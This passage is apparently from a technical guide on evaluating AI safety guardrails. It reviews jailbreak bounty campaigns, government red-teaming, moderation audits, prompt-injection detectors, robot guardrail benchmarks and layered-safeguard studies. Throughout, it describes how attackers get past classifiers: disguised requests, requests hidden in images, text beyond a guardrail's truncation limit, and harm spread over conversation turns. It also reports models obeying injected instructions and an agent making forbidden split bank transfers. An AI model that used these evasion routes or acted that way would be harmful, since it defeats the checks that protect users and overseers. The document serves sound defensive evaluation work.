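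A language model graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model usually gave. An answer counted if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports reached that standard on all ten questions, and nine reached it on more than six. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the result was obtained at a threshold that no company could use. Many of the best-scoring reports also exploited the grader more than the classifiers. Some earned points for length, and others reworded the question into a much less harmful one. The choice of questions mattered too, since the hardest was beaten in four reports and the easiest in more than 30.

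One report at first looked like a complete success. The output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an error in the deployment code let up to 128 more tokens reach the participant after a flag. A test of the classifier alone would have recorded a correct block, as it would for a guardrail left in detect-only mode.

The researchers also replayed a random 10% of the participants' prompts to versions of the system with parts removed:

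| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier stopped about six of every seven attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. The researchers think the rate was this low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so even a full answer often didn't count as harmful.

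The same adaptation makes the 2% hard to interpret. Participants wrote their prompts to beat both classifiers. Someone facing only the input classifier would have written different ones, so the true attack success rate against that classifier alone could be well above 2%. Saved attacks are a fixed test set, not an adaptive test, for any system other than the one people wrote them for.

### A fixed set and a public test of the improved classifiers

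Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers that refused far fewer harmless requests. They tested these classifiers on about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single way of altering the prompts got answers to all ten questions in the set.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a model guarded by this kind of classifier online for a week and invited the public to break it. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations over an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody got the model to answer all eight of the demo's questions in the first five days. Four people did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a strategy that Anthropic judged to be universal. Tests on the fixed set hadn't indicated that such a strategy existed. However, the demo used eight questions and a different grader,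 so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

Anthropic gives two reasons why its demo was easier to beat than a real product. Participants learned almost at once from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for all seven days of the test, so that participants could study one target. In production, it could retrain them and investigate accounts that repeatedly set them off. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker could keep trying for longer than seven days.

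The grader also made errors. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning an improved grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. That share is small, but a campaign's result depends on a few successes, so testers should check ungraded answers by hand before they report that no attack succeeded.

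### Findings per query in the 2026 campaigns

Cunningham and colleagues ran the same kind of campaign against four systems, with eight questions and the same half-detail standard. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the eight. Because some systems received far more attempts than others, they divide the number of these findings by the number of queries. The intervals in this table are not theirs. They come from the usual exact method for counts of rare, independent events:

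| System | Protected model | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

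The production system screens every exchange with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal features. The system passes suspicious exchanges to a separate exchange classifier and combines the two scores.

The paper states that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer findings per query than the separate pair. The printed rates give 2.1, but this difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty. If both systems had the same true rate per query, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 findings about 25% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 19, so these two campaigns alone can't show that the new design is better.

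Pooling the results gives somewhat stronger evidence. The three systems that judge a reply together with its prompt had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, and a split at least that favourable to them would occur by chance about 4–5% of the time. The calculation assumes queries are independent, but one participant may send hundreds of versions of a single idea, so all these intervals are probably too narrow.

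The comparison has other problems. The systems guarded different models, as the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, because the 2025 results suggested that the classifiers account for most of the robustness. That is plausible but remains an assumption for newer models. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. To leave out people who had joined for other reasons, they counted queries only from accounts whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This filter would also exclude a very skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers.

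The time that participants needed supports the same conclusion, though it is based on even fewer cases. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate pair got answers to all eight questions, and participants reported spending 27 hours on each, on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. An estimated 1,736 hours of work on the production system produced one high-risk finding, which came after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

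Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system either. By the rule of three, zero findings in 569,000 queries gives an upper limit of about five per million queries. But a footnote in the paper says that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The limit therefore applies only to bounty participants, just as a limit from English prompts applies only to English prompts. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

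### The context that an isolated test must include

Cunningham and colleagues moved to an exchange classifier after attackers had made the protected model disguise its answers, but a classifier may need to see the prompt even when the answer is not disguised. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes, "Crush it into her food and she won't notice." This is good advice if the customer asked how to give a cat its worming tablet, but it breaks the rule against helping to drug another person if the customer asked how to sedate a flatmate. An output-only guardrail sees the same text in both cases and has to classify it the same way, so it will be wrong in one of them whatever its threshold.

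This means the sentence alone has no correct label in an isolated test. A labeller who sees only saved replies will probably mark this one as allowed, and the test will then count the guardrail's failure as a success. Labellers need the whole exchange, even when the guardrail gets only part of it. The test report can then separate misses the guardrail could have avoided from those it lacked the information to catch.

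If the guardrail does read the whole exchange, each test case has to contain everything it would receive in production, including earlier messages and any retrieved documents the application passes to it. The tester can reuse the matched pairs from the last section, keeping the reply fixed and changing the prompt from allowed to disallowed. If the verdict never changes, the guardrail is probably judging the reply alone.

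A classifier's results on inputs don't carry over to exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues used their input classifier as the exchange classifier without retraining it. It worked well, but its miss rate on prompts alone wouldn't have predicted how well.

When a classifier reads a reply as the model writes it, how early it flags also matters, because it can stop the rest of the reply but can't withdraw the part the user has already seen. In their tests on saved exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they concede that this may understate the attack success rate. An isolated test can avoid the problem by feeding the classifier the reply in the same batches as in production and recording where it first flags. If the flag comes after the last disallowed sentence, it should count as a miss.

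Those saved exchanges show how a campaign can supply material for isolated tests. The test set had about 7,000 exchanges, all from participants whose work was not in the classifiers' training data. Splitting by person is stricter than splitting by prompt, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The researchers set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat so that the miss rates would be comparable. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks and performed nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which needs much more compute.

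Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary guardrails. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test set, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

### AISI's tests of several companies' safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute attacks complete systems, with the companies' cooperation, and has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later. A publicly known method worked on the first system, but the second required a new one.

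Each measured time comes from one search by a skilled team, so the ratio is rough, and a less experienced attacker would need longer. Still, search time reveals a difference between two systems that would look equally bad by attack success rate, since the final attacks on both worked about equally well.

The institute also found that protection varied by company and by subject. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Within a single system, it was often much easier to get answers to questions outside biology, which the institute attributes partly to monitoring models built for a single category of misuse. An average over subjects would hide this difference, as it did in the fixed sets described earlier.

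In a public competition, more capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. Capability on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute adds that a better model can be easier to attack if its guardrail stays the same, because the model may understand a language or encoding that the guardrail doesn't. A company that upgrades its protected model should therefore retest the old guardrail on inputs that only the new model understands.

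Later tests produced similar results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which may describe the same exercise, reports that the team took about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes its findings to the companies. Its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic alone revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

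None of these results gives a guardrail's miss rate, because the protected model's own refusals may account for many of the failed attacks. The institute's experts or the company would have to rerun the failed attacks against the guardrail alone to find out.

### Classifier figures in developers' safety reports

AI developers publish safety reports, often called system cards, when they release a model. A percentage in one of these reports may describe the model, a guardrail or the two together, and readers need some care to tell which.

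*Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, describes several layers, including the model's trained refusals, separate safety classifiers and later detection of abusive accounts. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new techniques for training the model, so the improvement is in the protected model. The refusal rates don't measure the classifiers' miss rate, which could have been 5% or 50% in either release.

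A second example, which does involve a classifier, is the monitor OpenAI added to its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, it detects prompts about dangerous biological and chemical materials and tells the model to withhold advice. AI CERTs, a training company, reports a 98.7% block rate for risky prompts in a simulation. This figure is second-hand and should carry little weight until it is checked against OpenAI's own report. Even if it is correct, it measures only recall, and judging the classifier also requires its false alarm rate.

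A simulation on saved prompts also can't show what people would have tried after the monitor blocked them. Some would have rephrased their prompts, so the 98.7% covers only first attempts. A developer can make such a figure more informative by reporting how the prompts were collected, how many people wrote them, and whether the monitor was screening those people's prompts at the time.

### Audits of commercial moderation services

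Outsiders can test a guardrail that is already in use if its vendor sells direct access. Hartmann and colleagues, whose matched pairs the last section described, also sent four public collections of labelled text to five commercial services. Two of the collections show how much the type of hate speech matters. Civil Comments contains fairly long and mostly explicit comments, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults:

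| Service | Misses, Civil Comments | Misses, SBIC | False alarms, Civil Comments | False alarms, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 25.1% | 7.5% | 12.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 53.4% | 17.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 55.0% | 3.3% | 21.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28.1% | 42.0% | 20.4% | 32.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 22.4% | 58.4% | 50.3% |

Every service missed a larger share of the implicit hate. Google's service had a low miss rate on Civil Comments, but it also blocked more than half of the harmless comments. From another collection, the researchers gave it 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and it classified 385 of the 400 as toxic.

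One of the audit's figures for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen needs correcting before anyone uses it. The audit gives a miss rate of 33.2%, a false alarm rate of 5.6% and an accuracy of 70.3%, but in a set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, those error rates would give an accuracy of about 81%. A miss rate near 54% would fit the other two figures and would be close to the service's 53.4% miss rate on SBIC.

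The audit covers services that companies were using, which is an advantage over tests of downloadable research models. It doesn't show what readers of any website saw, because customers choose their own thresholds and some send uncertain cases to human moderators instead of blocking them. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, advises against full automation. The audit also drew its text from existing collections, so it is an isolated test of live products on fixed datasets.

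Hartmann and colleagues ran their first two experiments in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them in June and July. But live products change, and three of the five services disclosed no date for their models, so a customer reading the audit now can't tell whether it still applies to the product. The researchers published their method, so the customer can rerun at least part of the audit.

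### False alarms in real traffic

Observing a guardrail on real traffic shows the mix of requests that users actually send, which neither campaigns nor test sets can show. The cautious way to do this is a shadow deployment, in which the guardrail classifies live traffic and logs its verdicts without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their production system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

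A threshold set on public data can also produce a different refusal rate in production. The exchange classifier and the separate input and output classifiers were both calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the separate classifiers refused 0.073%, almost twice as much. A tester who knew only the WildChat figure would have expected the two systems to be equally strict.

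In its summary of the work, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. That older figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic reported that the increase wasn't statistically significant. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. The exchange and two-stage systems, at 0.038% and 0.036%, flagged less traffic than the final one. The final system's clearest advantage is that it needs less than a twentieth of the computation of the separate pair.

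The summary also gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, although the figure includes correct flags. Someone has to read the flagged exchanges to separate correct flags from false ones. At that rate, an application with a million exchanges a month would have 500 to read, which is feasible.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A guardrail with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms, because disallowed requests are rare. If p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r the share of those that the guardrail catches, and f the false alarm rate, then

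share of flags that are correct = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and the guardrail catches 90% of harmful exchanges and falsely flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

Raising recall to 98.7%, the figure attributed to OpenAI's monitor, would increase the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would increase it to 47%. Recall reported without a false alarm rate is therefore of little use for judging a deployed classifier. On a test set where half of the texts are harmful, the original guardrail would be right in 99.9% of its flags, so precision measured on a balanced set can't be used to estimate precision in production.

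Whether it is tolerable that only 8% of flags are correct depends on what the application does with them. If it sends them to a second classifier, that classifier must clear about 1,000 harmless exchanges. If it suspends an account after each flag, it will suspend about eleven innocent users for every guilty one.

### Misses that traffic does not show

The flag rate says almost nothing about misses. These three invented guardrails each flag 500 of a million exchanges, the same 0.05% as Anthropic's production system:

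| Harmful exchanges | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 490 | 90 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 410 | 910 | 91% |

Reviewers who read all 500 flags could tell the second guardrail from the others, because only 10 of its flags would be correct. They couldn't tell the first from the third, because both have 90 correct flags and the 910 misses are among the 999,500 exchanges that nobody has read.

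The only way to find misses in traffic is to read some of what the guardrail let through. A simple random sample is very inefficient. In the earlier example, 10 of the 998,910 unflagged exchanges are misses, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 on average to find one, and roughly a quarter of a million for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Classifier scores make misses easier to find. In a system like Anthropic's, where a probe escalates 5.5% of traffic and the final decision blocks 0.05%, about 54,500 exchanges per million are escalated but not blocked. If that group contained eight of the ten misses in a million exchanges, reviewers would find one miss in every 6,800 exchanges they read from it. They could estimate the group's total by reading half of it and doubling the number of misses they found.

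They would still have to sample the other 945,000. A guardrail scores disallowed texts in a blind spot about as low as harmless ones, so a review confined to suspicious exchanges would overlook the most important misses. Running a different guardrail over the logs and reading the cases where the two disagree can help, provided the two guardrails don't share blind spots. This work involves reading ordinary people's conversations, so the company needs a lawful basis, strict access limits and a short retention period before it starts.

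Monitoring accounts that trigger many flags has the same limitation. It works well against someone who is still experimenting, since most early attempts fail and get flagged. It doesn't catch someone who starts with a method the guardrail always misses, because their account has no flags.

An isolated test can fill part of this gap because the tester knows how many disallowed texts went in. If the guardrail catches 90% of them and reviewers confirm 90 correct flags in a month of traffic, the company can estimate that users sent about 100 disallowed requests. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the test set matches those requests. If the guardrail catches only 9% of the disallowed requests that real users send, 90 correct flags mean users sent about 1,000, and the company could not detect the error from the flags alone.

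## Experiments that measure the guardrail and the application together

Researchers measure how often a guardrail's misses lead to harm by sending the same attacks through the guardrail and the protected model and recording how both respond.

### How often a miss becomes harm

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three guardrails that look for prompt injections in material the model reads, such as an email it has to summarise. They were a detector from ProtectAI and a larger and a smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it blocked 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, and kept that threshold fixed. On 210 documents that each contained an injected instruction, the ProtectAI detector missed 68%, the larger Prompt Guard 56% and the smaller one 95%.

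Biswas then asked two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had no other defence, to summarise the same documents. The larger model followed 41% of the injected instructions and the smaller one 43%. A successful attack is less serious here than in a test about weapons, because 150 of the 210 instructions were only meant to change the form of the answer, such as its language.

Putting the two sets of results together shows whether the detectors at least caught the injections that worked best. The table gives the share of injections that each model obeyed:

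| Detector | Larger model, missed | Larger model, caught | Smaller model, missed | Smaller model, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 38% | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 44% | 37% | 41% | 45% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 42% | 27% | 44% | 18% |

Missed and caught injections show no clear difference in success rate. The missed ones succeed more often in some comparisons and less often in others, the 95% intervals overlap in all six, and the smaller Prompt Guard caught only 11 injections. Biswas concludes that missed injections succeed about as often as caught ones, which is slightly stronger than the data support. For ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard, the success rate among missed injections could be anywhere from about 22 points lower to 6 points higher than among caught ones. The results do rule out the possibility that most misses are too weak to matter, because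 the low end of every interval for missed injections is above 30%.

The paper's title refers to the detectors' confidence. Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 minus the score over all missed attacks, so a severity near 1 means the detector scored its misses as almost certainly safe. Severity was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. However, the thresholds that gave 1% false alarms were only 0.004 to 0.028. A missed attack always scores below the threshold, so severity had to be above 0.972 for all three detectors.

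Calibration error, the average gap between a detector's scores and the true frequency of attacks, is a more informative measure. The larger Prompt Guard had an error of only 0.062 on a set of 60 documents with injected scams or misinformation and 778 harmless ones. On the 60 attacks alone, the error was 0.907, so the average attack scored about 0.09. Attacks made up just 7% of the set, so even large errors on them added little to the overall figure.

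The same detector still caught 78% of those 60 attacks, because its threshold was 0.004. Poor calibration matters little if the application only compares scores with a well-chosen threshold. But if a developer assumed that any score below 0.1 was safe, most of the attacks would probably get through.

The difference between a miss and a harmful result is easier to measure with robots, because a simulator can check whether the harm happened. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot, with OpenAI's GPT-4o planning its actions. Some of the guardrails use written rules or several language models instead of one trained classifier. The test used 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that would start a fire, reworded with five attack methods. The bypass rate, a kind of miss rate, is the share of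 dangerous episodes in which the guardrail never stepped in. The hazard success rate is the share in which the harm occurred in the simulated home.

| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% |
| RoboGuard | 82.1% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| EMBGuard, reading the instruction | 33.1% | 19.7% |
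| MADRA | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% |

AgentSpec and RoboGuard both let through about four in five dangerous instructions, but the robot did harm much less often with RoboGuard. The researchers attribute the difference to RoboGuard asking the planner for a new plan after rejecting one. That explanation doesn't quite fit their definition of a bypass. If RoboGuard had never stepped in during 82.1% of episodes, it could have prevented harm only in the other 17.9%, and the hazard rate would have stayed near 30% or higher. The bypass rate probably includes episodes in which RoboGuard rejected one plan and accepted the next.

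Against one of the five attacks, RoboSafe had a bypass rate of 4.01% and a hazard rate of 4.35%, so at least one harmful result followed an intervention. RoboSafe checks each movement just before the robot makes it, and by then the robot may already have carried out part of a dangerous plan. Harm can't follow a block by an input guardrail in a chat application, because the guardrail acts before the model answers.

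RoboSafe's low rates also look less impressive given its false alarms. It intervened in about 93% of dangerous episodes and 91% of safe tasks, so it hardly distinguished between them. The robot completed 11.3% of the safe tasks with RoboSafe and 64.8% without a guardrail.

### Which part produced the refusal

Outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal came from the guardrail or the protected model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that anyone who runs the test can separate the two without collecting more data. In their set-up, a block makes the application return a fixed refusal text without calling the model. The researchers counted exact copies of that text as the guardrail's blocks and had a language model find the refusals among the other replies. The guardrail's share of the refusals is then

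share = guardrail's blocks ÷ (guardrail's blocks + model's refusals)

They calculated this for WildGuard in front of two open models that accept text and images, using 100 prompts for each combination of model and attack:

| What WildGuard received | WildGuard's blocks | Model's refusals | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disallowed text, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
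| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can't happen in a real application, because an attacker doesn't supply the plain version of the request. It can happen in a test if the code passes the wrong text to the guardrail. The researchers found that a widely used benchmark stores the plain and disguised versions side by side without marking which is which. They found no published result distorted by this mistake, so the size of the problem is unknown. Someone testing a guardrail in isolation can make the same mistake by running it on a benchmark's plain requests. In this experiment, that would have given WildGuard a miss rate of 2%, although it missed at least 70% of the disguised requests.

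The first row describes a gap that a user can exploit in a real application. When requests were in images, two applications built on the same model looked almost equally safe. The one with an image-reading guardrail refused 100 of 100 requests, and the one with a text-only guardrail refused 91. But the image-reading guardrail had blocked 99 of the 100 refused requests, while the text-only guardrail had blocked none of the 91. With a second model, which usually answered such requests, the attack success rate was 60% without a guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the image-reading guardrail.

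The text-only guardrails didn't block any harmless image requests either. The application's code dropped the image before calling them, so their result isn't evidence of poor accuracy. Using a guardrail that accepts images helped, but retraining the text-only ones would not have.

The share of refusals also doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented. In the second row of the table, WildGuard blocked 28–30 of every 100 disguised requests, but the attack success rate was only 9–20 points lower than for the same model without a guardrail. So perhaps a third to two thirds of its blocks prevented a harmful answer, and the model would have failed or refused on the rest. Because an input guardrail runs before the model, its count of blocked prompts includes every one that both would have stopped. To measure the guardrail's contribution, a tester has to run the same attacks with it switched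 on and off.

A model can also appear safe because software limits what its tools can do. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two language models with access to a simulated bank, which had a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and the other recorded them but let them through. None of the prompts was an attack. For requests that needed some arithmetic before the transfer, the paper reports that Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%.

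Yu and colleagues take the gap as evidence that blocking actions can hide how often a model attempts violations. That is true in general, but these two numbers aren't evidence for it. The 82% comes from the version that blocked violations and the 41% from the version that allowed them, so blocking can't explain why the second figure is lower. Inconsistent denominators may partly explain the gap. The paper gives 50 runs per condition in one place and 100 in another, and 41 violations would be 82% of 50 runs or 41% of 100.

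The comparison between text and tools is more convincing. Llama 3.1 never suggested breaking the rules when it had no tools, but with the same prompts and a transfer tool, its violation rate ranged from 12% to 85%, depending on the kind of request. A safety test of only the text replies would have predicted almost nothing about the model's transfers.

### Guardrails that miss the same prompts

Many applications run more than one guardrail, and the value of the second depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. If two guardrails read the same text, have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their misses have a correlation of r, then

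joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With two miss rates of 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09r:

| Correlation between misses | Share of disallowed texts that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

If the two guardrails' misses have a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many texts get past both as would if the misses were independent. The second guardrail is still worth having, because it stops nearly half of what gets past the first.

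The correlation by itself can mislead when the miss rates differ. If one guardrail misses 10% of texts and the other 40%, r can't exceed about 0.41. At that value, the second guardrail misses everything the first one misses, so it adds no protection to the first. Running both guardrails on the same prompts and counting the ones that both miss is simpler, and it can be done in an isolated test, without the protected model.

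Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure correlated failure in seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is easy to attack. The safeguards were a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two text filters, two probes that read Vicuna's internal features, a cautionary instruction, and a method that takes a majority vote over answers to several altered copies of each prompt. An automated attacker searched for ways to get answers to 100 disallowed requests, adapting to each safeguard in turn, and the researchers repeated the search three times.

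The attacker succeeded in 74% of attempts against the model alone and in 3% with the guard model. None of the other six safeguards brought the rate below 65%. The researchers then switched to an attacker that used a language model to rewrite its own prompts and made about a thirtieth as many attempts. This attacker succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% of the time with the guard model. Most of its failures with the guard model in place therefore can't be credited to the guard model, though Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81% failure rate as evidence that it isn't useless.

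Among the six weaker safeguards, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Many shared weaknesses could explain these figures, but so could the fact that some requests are easier to get answered than others, even without a safeguard. Two separate searches against the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that baseline by more than 0.026, which is far too little to detect when a typical 95% interval was 0.34 wide. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation between safeguards by 71%.

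The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11. But the guard model let so few attacks through that there was little to correlate, so these low values aren't good evidence of independence. The study therefore doesn't establish whether any two safeguards share blind spots, though it does show that correlations from red-team results need to be compared with a baseline without safeguards.

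These correlations also shouldn't be used in the formula above, because the attacker wrote different prompts for each safeguard. To get comparable figures, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. One text filter and one probe then had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the attacks. Their thresholds, chosen to block 1% of ordinary instructions, were too high.

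Testing safeguards separately can overstate how well they work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the attack success rate against six safeguards, excluding the guard model, by counting the requests that had succeeded against every one of them separately. The estimate was 47%, but the rate was 57% when the attacker faced all six together. The best single safeguard allowed 65%, so combining them reduced the rate by 8 percentage points instead of the estimated 18.

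The gap was even larger for false refusals. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused with at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that were not refused with any single safeguard. No attacker was involved, so the parts must have affected one another. The cautionary instruction and the majority vote both change what the model reads, which can make it refuse more often. Two ordinary classifiers that only allow or block the same text can't interact in this way, so adding up their separate results should predict their combined effect much better.

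*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that probing a safeguard pipeline part by part exposed failures that standard attacks on the whole pipeline had missed.

The grader that scores the replies can bias all of these figures. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the grader was a language model with safety training, and it refused to score 240 of 8,003 replies. Most of those replies came from successful attacks, and a second grader judged 167 of the 240 harmful. Counting every refusal to score as a failed attack would have made the success rates for the unprotected model and the six weaker safeguards 7–9 points too low. The guard model's rate would have stayed at 3%, because the guard model had blocked nearly everything before the grader saw it. The bias would have made the guard model seem less useful than it was.

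Even the scores that the grader did give were uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 618 replies, most of which the grader had refused to score or had scored inconsistently, and judged 494 to be harmful, while the automated graders judged 402 to be harmful. An application test should therefore report unscored replies separately.

### Retrieved documents, long texts and conversations

The tester chooses the text that the guardrail reads in an isolated test, but in the application the developers' code assembles that text and may add material, truncate it or pass only part of a conversation.

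Many applications retrieve documents to help the model answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average for guardrails that checked the query. About 72% of those changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points even though the passages were harmless. Llama Guard 4 was the worst affected, changing its verdict on 24% of queries.

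A single passage caused most of the effect, and adding up to nine more made only a small difference, so length is unlikely to be the main cause. Neither asking some of the guardrails to reason for longer nor telling them how to treat the context helped much.

A guardrail's stability when checking queries didn't predict its stability when checking replies. GPT-oss-20B, an OpenAI model that the researchers used as a guardrail, was the second most stable of the five guardrails on queries but the least stable on replies, where adding the retrieved passages to its input changed about 15% of its verdicts.

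A developer could avoid the problem by running the guardrail on the user's query before adding any documents. The guardrail would then return the same result as in an isolated test of the query, but the documents, and any instructions hidden in them, would reach the model unchecked. The query and the documents probably need separate checks, each tested on the text it will receive.

Biswas's results show that document checks need to be tested on whole documents, because testing with the injected instructions alone can overestimate how well a detector works. The ProtectAI detector gave a set of innocuously worded injected instructions an average score of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside ordinary documents. Meaningless filler of the same length didn't lower the score, so the content of the documents caused the drop.

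*Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several common guardrails read far less text at once than the models they protect and can miss disallowed requests in long inputs that the model still understands. Truncation may also have affected Biswas's miss rates, because Biswas placed the injected instructions at the end of the documents and cut every input to 512 tokens. The detector wouldn't have received the instruction in any document longer than that. It would also miss these instructions in an application with the same limit, but the remedy would be to change the code that prepares the text rather than the detector.

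If a company logs how many tokens the guardrail processed and how many the model received, it can, without writing any attacks, find requests where the guardrail missed some of the text. In those requests, the guardrail's count is lower than the model's. Splitting a long text into pieces makes the counts match, but the guardrail may still classify each piece without the context of the others.

Conversations have the same problem over time. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) argues that most safety tests still judge single messages, although users can spread a harmful request over many. It proposes also measuring how long a guardrail takes to detect that a conversation has become risky. *Poly-Guard* (2025) gives some figures for a guardrail called LLM Guard, on test material based on the rules of three American lawyers' associations:

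| Rules | Miss rate, single requests | Miss rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association | 52.7% | 68.3% |
| California | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Florida | 56.2% | 80.4% |

LLM Guard caught less when it had to judge conversations. Its false alarm rate was 0.5% or lower throughout, so the extra misses did not come with noticeably fewer false alarms.

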